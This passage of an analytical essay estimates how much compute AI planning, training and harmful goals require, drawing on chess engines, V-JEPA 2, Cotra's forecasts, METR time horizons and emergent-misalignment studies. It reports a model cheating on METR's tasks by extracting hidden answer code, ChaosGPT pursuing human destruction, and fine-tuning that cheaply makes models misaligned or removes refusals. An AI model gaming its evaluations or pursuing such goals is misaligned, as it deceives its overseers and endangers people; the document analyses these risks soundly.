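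Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, and 65 per cent with a box. Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements without any search, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. There were only ten trials per task in each laboratory, and the two models had learned from different data, so the comparison suggests that planning helps but does not show how much of the gap it explains.

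The researchers' comparison with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates video of what would happen, shows why a compact internal state matters. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per movement, even with a tenth as many candidates per round as V-JEPA 2. That is about 150 times as long per prediction, and Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2's method as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning, in which a model learns the predictable and relevant parts of the future instead of reconstructing every detail.

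V-JEPA 2 divides an image into 256 patches and treats each as a token, so by the 2-FLOP rule, encoding one image takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The 8,000 predictions it makes to choose one movement take about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The table compares V-JEPA 2 with the game-playing programs. All its FLOP figures are rough estimates based on the networks' published sizes.

| System | FLOP to recognise one situation | Futures examined per action | FLOP per planned action | Ratio |
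|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | 10¹⁰ | 50 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 8 |
| AlphaZero, chess, in training | 3 × 10⁹ | 800 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 800 |
| V-JEPA 2, robot arm | 5 × 10¹¹ | 8,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2,400 |
| AlphaZero, chess, one-minute move | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.8 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 4.8 million |

The ratio in the last column ranges from under ten to several million, so no single multiplier converts the computation needed for recognition into the computation needed for planning. However, one modern data-centre chip could perform even the largest computation in the table in about a minute.

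The robot's figure also covers very little planning. The system planned only one movement ahead, and each movement was at most about 13 centimetres. For the pick-and-place tasks, people had to supply two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. Assran and colleagues say that planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors build up from step to step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With ten options per step, a five-step plan has 100,000 possible sequences.

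The intermediate pictures avoid this growth by dividing a long search into short ones. A planner that works over days has to divide its problem in a similar way, into steps such as "hire a lorry" that each cover many small movements. The computing power needed for long-range planning therefore depends heavily on whether the system can find good intermediate goals, a task that people did for V-JEPA 2.

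### Paying in training or at run time

A program can also do much of its planning in advance. Ruoss and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate 15.3 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each, which would take a single machine about 8,864 days. They trained networks to predict the score Stockfish would give any move. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position. It picks the move with the best predicted score without working through the opponent's replies.

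Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2299. Ratings from different groups of opponents are hard to compare, but the difference is a reason to be careful about calling the network grandmaster-level.

Playing without search did not save much arithmetic. A board and a move together make 79 tokens, so 30 runs of the search-free network take about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP. AlphaZero's smaller network uses about the same amount at run time for 400 simulations, and with those it rated higher in the researchers' own tournament, at 2470 against 2299. The two programs learned in different ways, so this is not a controlled test of search.

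Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, can choose each move with a single pass through its neural network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of its networks, which has 15 layers and rates all the possible moves at once. The paper describes the network's play without search as grandmaster level and reports that it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. That player was well below grandmaster strength, so the match alone is weak evidence that the network plays at that level.

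Both networks can play without searching because their training data came from search. Stockfish searched to produce the data for Ruoss and colleagues, and Leela's networks learn from games in which the program searches before every move. Generating this data takes most of the computing power used in training. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play games against itself and only 64, of a newer type, to adjust the network. For board games, MuZero used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for adjusting the network. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which reports on similar programs trained to play Connect Four and Pentago, leaves the adjustment steps out of its compute totals because they take so little compute by comparison.

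Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the exchange rate between the two ways of paying. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and then varied how much they searched at run time. On a board of nine by nine cells, ten times as much training compute allowed a model to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the running compute. In symbols, for a fixed level of play,

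running compute ∝ (training compute)⁻¹·².

The exchange has a floor. Once the search has shrunk to a single position, further training can't make that model any cheaper to run.

Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily, because he had thought of run-time compute as much cheaper than training compute. On reflection, he reasoned that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions. He also found that perfect play needs seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. So the compute needed for planning can rise very quickly as a problem grows, whether it is used in training or at run time.

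At this rate, multiplying training compute by ten adds nine times the original training compute and removes fourteen fifteenths of the running compute. The extra training therefore reduces total compute if the model would otherwise have used more than about 9.6 times its original training compute in running. A company with millions of users may well pass that point. A hobbyist running one copy never will, but can download the company's model and benefit from its training. Heavy training by large developers can therefore reduce the hardware an individual needs for a given level of planning.

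### Planning in words

Language models offer the same choice between training and running compute because of their structure. A model passes each token through a fixed series of layers, each of which needs the previous layer's results. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can perform at most 96 layers of dependent computation before it must produce a token. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but this doesn't help with problems where each step needs the answer to the previous one.

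Suppose someone hides a coin under one of several cups and swaps pairs of cups 500 times. A model with 96 layers that must answer immediately has too few layers to follow the coin one swap at a time. It needs a shortcut that combines many swaps at once, and it may not have learned one. If it can write down the coin's position after every swap, each step becomes easy, because the written token goes back in at the first layer and the model gets another 96 layers to work out the next position. A thousand tokens of written reasoning allow 96,000 layers of dependent computation instead of 96.

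This is an important reason models give better answers when developers let them spend more compute on intermediate steps, as the *International AI Safety Report* describes. More compute in training can also reduce the compute needed to run a model, and vice versa. A model that has learned a shortcut can answer in a few tokens, while another has to write out the steps. But Jones's rate of fifteen to ten comes from one board game, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for language models. His strongest models also played almost perfectly, whereas most real-world tasks have no known perfect play to measure against.

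The running cost follows from the 2-FLOP rule. Consider a task that takes a million tokens on a model with 30 billion active parameters:

2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

A million tokens is about a fifth of what Bollinger and colleagues think a highly active agent could write in a day. Generating them takes about as much arithmetic as 60 million AlexNet classifications, or four of AlphaZero's one-minute chess moves. An H100 at its full rated speed would do this much arithmetic in one minute, though a chip generating text for a single user runs far below that speed. The estimate leaves out attention, which could add a good deal if the model works with a long context.

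The comparison with chess shows that planning in words can be economical, but it is wasteful for problems that need many small, exact steps. Considering one chess position in 100 tokens would take the model 6 × 10¹² FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as AlphaZero's network needs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reports that no language model is known to have reached competition-level chess through written reasoning. It describes OpenAI's o3, which won a 2025 exhibition between such models, as the best of them. Stockfish and Leela, which search with specialised networks, had ratings of 3652 and 3444 in April 2026.

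Planning in words takes little computation when each step stands for many physical movements. V-JEPA 2 uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to choose a movement of 13 centimetres. With the same computation, the language model above can write 20,000 tokens, enough to plan a delivery across a country in some detail. Its training text already contains useful steps such as "hire a lorry", so it doesn't have to search through individual hand movements. The token count doesn't measure the plan's quality, though, and a model with wrong information about the road network can write 20,000 tokens of useless directions.

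These figures suggest that the amount of arithmetic needed to run a system is unlikely to be the main obstacle to dangerous planning. They do not establish that 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷ FLOP is enough for a harmful plan that works. Chess programs have exact rules or a very good model of the game, and they receive a clear result after every game. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in its nine hours of training. A system trying to steal money would have to predict people and institutions, and could not get that much practice with them.

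### Why classifiers tend to become agents

If recognition takes less computing power than planning and is safer, developers could in principle build systems that recognize things but don't plan. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a similar approach called "tool AI", a system that gives people information and leaves the actions to them. His example was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car.

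Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this arrangement is unstable for two reasons. The first is economic. People want the result of an action more than advice about it, and a human who has to approve each step slows the system down. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. As the software improves, the gain from removing the human grows. Branwen accepts that law, or fear of rare disasters, may delay that removal, but expects the pressure to remain.

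The other reason is that choosing actions can make a system more capable. Such a system can also choose which data to learn from, which parts of an input deserve more computation and when to consult an outside source. Branwen adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action except to answer, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

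The economic argument seems stronger to me than the one about ability.

Language models learned much of what they know by predicting fixed text datasets, without choosing any actions, so a system can become very capable before it becomes an agent. But this kind of training can still produce agent-like behavior. Branwen considered the danger of planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents.

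Turning such a tool into an agent also takes little extra compute. Karnofsky describes a tool as calculating which action would best serve some purpose and then displaying it, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries the action out. Most of the compute goes into the calculation, which the tool already does. The agent also has to run in a loop, and the extra compute for this grows with the number of tokens it reads and writes.

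## The compute needed to train a system that plans

Training can do much of a planner's computation in advance, and premise 3 is that enough compute exists for that training. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known estimate of how much is needed. Developers have since done enough large training runs to test much of her estimate.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, uses this term for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra used the brain's running compute as a guide to the size of the model, then estimated how much training a model of that size would need.

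The middle step is the hardest, since nobody had trained such a model. Cotra used several biological reference points, which she called anchors. The smallest is one human lifetime. A person turns 30 after about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has performed about 10²⁴ FLOP by that age. Cotra's median for this anchor is ten thousand times higher, about 10²⁸ FLOP, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

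Other anchors treat the system as an artificial neural network that learns by trial. In simplified form,

training compute = *F* × *H* × *D*,

where *F* is the compute the model needs for one second of experience and *D* is the number of trials it learns from. *H* is the horizon, meaning how many seconds of experience go by in each trial before the model can tell how well it did. A photograph classifier finds out at once. A system learning to run a business might have to wait a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so each trial would take 30 million times as much compute as a one-second trial. In Cotra's method, *H* is the price of planning. She considered horizons of seconds, weeks and years, and the longest gives a median of about 10³⁸ FLOP.

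The largest anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Nematode worms are so numerous that they account for nearly all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, puts this anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's median for 2020 was about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

These medians are based on the algorithms of 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirements every two to three and a half years, chips to become cheaper, and developers to spend more. Her median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

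### Yudkowsky's reply and the record since

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that biological quantities do not constrain artificial designs. He argued that evolution and engineers work differently, so the computation done by a brain, or by worms' nervous systems over half a billion years, is a poor guide to how much the first successful program will use. He also thought that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten compares the change he expected to the arrival of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but engineers could by 1920.

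Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date rather than pick an exact one.

Cotra's basic assumption, that AI improves roughly in step with effective compute, has held up well. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gains in how efficiently algorithms use it. But she underestimated how fast it would grow. John Crox checked her assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model, against data from the research group Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, because each year developers used 3.6 times as much compute and used it 3.0 times as efficiently. Over five years, the actual rate gives a 140,000-fold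 increase, compared with 600-fold at the expected rate.

Most of that gap comes from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year instead of 200. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at classifying images had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 70 per cent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system. But matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's version gives 2030 instead of 2043.

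Yudkowsky was therefore closer on the date, but so far not for the reason he emphasised. The gains came from more compute and steady improvements to existing methods, and no new kind of AI has replaced those methods. The choice of anchor, which attracted much of the criticism, mattered less than the growth rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes Cotra's forecast.

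### The size of actual training runs

Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest published estimate for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. There seem to be no reliable public figures for the leading closed models of 2026, so the largest training run to date may well be bigger.

| Training run or anchor | FLOP |
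|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About 10²³ |
| 30 years of a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's anchor with a horizon of years | 10³⁸ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

A fair comparison must account for better algorithms. If they tripled what each FLOP could achieve every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. That is more than the lifetime anchor but only about a billionth of the anchor with a horizon of years.

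Models of this size can nevertheless complete tasks that take a person hours, even though very little of their training consists of trials that long. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token, which is a very short trial. Developers then train it further on longer tasks, usually ones whose results a computer can check. Much of what a model learns from short trials evidently carries over to long tasks, so learning to plan has taken far less compute than multiplying by *H* would suggest. It is uncertain how much longer the tasks can get before this stops working, since no one has shown that the same training produces good plans lasting a year.

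### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of task that models can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the duration of task, in human experts' working time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has each model attempt them, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the curve is

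probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a *b* of 0.7, an illustrative value, the probability reaches 80 per cent only for tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes.

A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails at about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. It may finish the others much faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model has worked alone for 12 hours.

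Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* give these values:

| Model | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours |
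| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR originally estimated that it had doubled every seven months since 2019.

METR considers the top of this scale unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so one or two results can change the estimate a lot. David Rein of METR said its staff "really mean it" when they call the measurement extremely noisy.

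Cheating is another cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's wide range. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depends on how METR counts such runs, and METR does not consider either figure a sound measure of the model's ability.

Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans may also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for models, while above that range longer tasks are steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,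 though both are tenfold increases. Most of the jump in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours is better evidence of progress in planning.

In November 2026 METR released a new version of its measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities still show exponential growth.

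A rough calculation suggests that if training runs stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the horizon would double every eight or nine months instead of every four. Newsroom America gives the four-month rate for METR's earlier plot. That is an eightfold rise each year, while effective compute rose 10.7-fold. If the relation is a power law, the horizon grows as effective compute to the power of 0.88, so better algorithms alone would raise it about 2.6-fold a year. The calculation probably understates the slowdown, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. It also assumes that compute drives the horizon, and the fact that both rose together over a few years is weak evidence of that.

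### From long tasks to sustained operation

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, described sustained autonomous operation as not yet feasible. Measurements since then weaken that judgement for well-defined software work. A model with a horizon of at least 16 hours can often complete tasks that would take a programmer two working days.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the trend implies. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

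The two sets of results can both be right. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can check. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the work was done well. An agent trying to survive and gather resources for months would face conditions more like these. The February judgement therefore looks out of date for long coding tasks, but neither METR's horizons nor Naam's data overturns it for open-ended operation.

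### Can more compute produce a reliable planner?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, have long argued that more compute will not turn a language model into a reliable planner. LeCun says a language model produces one token at a time without a proper model of the world to test plans in, so its mistakes accumulate. He favours systems that plan in an internal state, as V-JEPA 2 does. Marcus argues that neural networks learn patterns from their training data, fail in situations that differ too much from it, and need a separate mechanism for explicit reasoning.

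If each step of a plan succeeds with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the plan, then a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Boaz Barak's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, which is excellent for answering single questions. Its chance of making no mistake is 36 per cent over 20 steps and 0.6 per cent over 100. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time would have a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps.

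Barak expected the last few points of reliability to take a lot of compute. He suggested that making errors *k* times rarer takes *k*ᵃ times as much compute, with *a* greater than 1. If *a* were 2, a plan ten times as long, which needs errors to be ten times rarer, would take 100 times the compute. Larger models also need more training data, so training costs grow roughly with the square of a model's size. He estimated that, at 2022 prices, training a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $50 billion, and training one with 100 trillion, about one for each synapse in the brain, would cost $5 trillion. He thought generally useful AI was probably achievable, but only with new ideas as well as scale.

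The growth in time horizons is strong evidence against the general form of the objection. Language models still write one token at a time, yet the tasks they complete have become 180 times as long in three years. The formula also assumes that no mistake can be corrected, but agents run their code, see that it fails and try again. METR's researchers attributed much of the early growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

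Later evidence fits Barak's position better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers also trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. These methods use a lot of compute, but simply enlarging a text predictor like GPT-3 would not have had the same effect.

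The objection still has some merit for tasks whose results a program cannot check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The chess results described above show that language models can also do poorly on problems with exact rules, at least when those problems need a long and precise search.

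Harmful plans include some tasks with clear feedback and others with little. An agent can usually tell whether it has gained access to an account, and can practise until it succeeds. It gets much less feedback on whether a business partner suspects it, or whether a government will act against it next month. If models remain weak at tasks with little feedback, they could still do serious damage in short operations, even if they couldn't keep what they gained.

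### How fast the cost of an ability falls

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, so smaller groups will later be able to train systems that only a large company can train today. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. The Epoch figure in Crox's comparison is about threefold, others have proposed about sixfold, and the highest estimates range from 16-fold to 60-fold.

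These rates do not all measure the same thing. Low estimates tend to cover improvements in how well a model learns to predict text from a given amount of compute. The highest estimates measure how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier leading model on particular tasks, so they include gains from better data, further training and learning from the outputs of larger models. The table applies each rate for three years to an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP, and assumes that H100s run at 40 per cent of their rated speed during training.

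| Yearly fall in compute | FLOP after three years | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 H100s for 100 days |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 H100s for 100 days |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 H100s for 100 days |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²² | 7 H100s for 100 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 H100 for 13 days |

After three years, the threefold and sixfold annual rates differ by a factor of eight. At either rate, a training run that only one of the largest companies could do comes within reach of a well-funded start-up or a university consortium, but not a household. The 60-fold rate seems very unlikely to hold for three years if it means training from scratch. It would imply that three years after GPT-4, someone could have trained its equal on one H100 in under three days. A small model that learns from a large model's answers can improve very fast, but someone has to train the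 large model first.

People can use open-weight models without training them, but these models trail the leading ones by the six months to a year estimated earlier. If horizons double every four months, a six-month lag means a horizon about a third as long, and a one-year lag means one an eighth as long. When the leading model has a horizon of 12 hours, open-weight models would then have horizons of between one and a half and four hours. They lag further behind the models that companies keep for internal use.

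### AI as a source of algorithmic progress

The compute needed to train a system that plans may be falling faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Over 11 weeks, they had examined internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people.

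The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its models' scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

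METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research but considers this figure very uncertain. The models mainly assist human researchers and do not yet replace them. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

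Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much."

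If the estimate is right, it greatly changes how much compute training needs. Suppose the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and that Anthropic's earlier growth matched the 10.7-fold yearly average. Doubling the pace would then square that growth, to about 114-fold a year. With compute still growing 3.6-fold, algorithms would have to supply a 32-fold gain each year instead of a threefold one. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.3, METR's lower figure, algorithms would supply only about a sixfold gain. The uncertainty in METR's result therefore covers most of the range that analysts of algorithmic progress dispute.

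Cotra now works at METR, and her expectations have changed a great deal since 2020. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also called for far more concrete evidence, which seems right because the main support for this result is secret.

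Progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI self-improvement as a competition between two effects. Better AI makes research more productive, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. If a small gain in ability raises research productivity by 3 per cent but makes further progress 4 per cent harder, the ratio of the two effects is 0.75, and the effect of the gain dies away over successive generations of models. If the ratio is above 1, gains build on one another. Progress can be rapid in either case, so METR's doubling does not by itself show whether Anthropic's ratio is above or below 1.

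Compute could also become the limit again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that research cannot speed up without more hardware for experiments, but he still considers it plausible that hardware will hold research back later. The benefits of some better algorithms may also appear only in larger training runs, in which case progress on algorithms would slow once those runs stopped growing.

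## How much compute a harmful goal adds

A capable planner takes a lot of compute to train, whatever its purpose. Premise 4 is that a harmful goal adds little to that amount, whether the goal comes from a person, from training or from the pursuit of a harmless task. In each case, the compute needed to supply the goal is separate from the compute needed to pursue it for long enough to do damage.

### Whether any goal can go with any ability

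The philosophical case for the premise is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His main reason for the thesis is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal and doesn't determine which one. He adds that even if there are moral facts, an agent could be excellent at planning without grasping or acting on them.

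A goal adds almost no compute if the system takes it as an input, but it requires training if it has to go into the weights. V-JEPA 2 receives its goal as a picture, and it does the same arithmetic whether the picture shows a cup on a table or on the floor. AlphaZero's network has learned which moves tend to win, so a version that tried to lose would need new training.

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, and he notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. He also acknowledges that a complex set of motives takes up memory and that connecting it to the agent's decisions takes processing power.

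Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for existential risk from AI relies on two senses of "intelligence". An AI beyond human control would need general intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to given ends. But they accept that a merely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. This concession is enough for premise 4, because Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous planner requires only instrumental skill.

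*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values are not fully separable, and that an AI told to make paperclips is highly unlikely to turn the Earth into them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, claiming only that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. The question here doesn't require superintelligence or arbitrary goals. Some people plan well and have cruel aims, so human-level planning is evidently compatible with harmful goals. If ability and good values tend to develop together, harmful planners may be rarer, but they would not necessarily need more compute.

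### A goal supplied by a person

In April 2023 an anonymous user instructed an AI program called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity and establish global dominance, among other goals. ChaosGPT was a copy of the open-source Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, with access to web search and a Twitter account. It looked up nuclear weapons, posted about the largest one ever tested and tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined, but it accomplished nothing beyond that.

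Instructions like these are perhaps 100 tokens long. A model with 30 billion active parameters, the example used earlier, would need 6 × 10¹² FLOP to read them, which would take an H100 six thousandths of a second at full speed. Instructions of the same length for planning a birthday party would need the same amount of compute. An agent may have to reread its instructions at every step, but this applies equally to agents with harmless goals.

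ChaosGPT had the goal of destroying humanity but lacked the ability to pursue it. It ran on GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes on METR's software tasks, and destroying humanity would take far longer. ChaosGPT's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a model with a horizon of many hours would do with the same 100 tokens.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful instructions. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 refused in some of the self-replication tests by Air and colleagues. Anyone who wants to use a company's model for harm has to get past these refusals and any monitoring by the company. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse, which takes very little compute.

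### A goal instilled by training

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it harmful much more generally. They fine-tuned several models, meaning they trained finished models a little further, on a small dataset of 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20 per cent of the time. In some answers it said that AI should enslave people. The rate was about 5 per cent for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

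*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as a bad coding habit.

By the 6*ND* rule, a model's training compute is proportional to the number of tokens it is trained on, so fine-tuning any model on a small fraction of its original number of tokens takes the same fraction of its original compute. If each example is 500 tokens long, 6,000 examples contain 3 million tokens, or about one three-millionth of an original 10 trillion. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on these examples takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or ten minutes on one H100 at full speed.

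Actual runs take somewhat longer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligning one model took 20 to 75 minutes on a single H100- or H200-class chip. An H100 running at its rated speed for 75 minutes would perform 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 6 × 10²³ FLOP in the earlier example of a full training run. The researchers used the same settings when they tried to train the models back to good behaviour, so trying to reverse the misalignment takes about as much compute as causing it.

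These runs fit on one chip partly because they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a 5,000 by 5,000 block of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers. A correction of rank *r* adjusts 10,000 × *r* numbers, which is 10,000 at rank 1 and 320,000 at rank 32.

A larger correction does not necessarily make a model more harmful. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models and covertly insecure code, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that raising the correction's rank from 1 to 64 reduced the share of coherent prose answers that were harmful from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter model showed a strong effect at low rank, but the two smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, showed almost none.

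Fine-tuning on other data can make much smaller models give harmful answers. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and one with half a billion parameters did so about 8 per cent of the time. A model of that size runs on a phone, though it is far too weak to carry out an elaborate plan.

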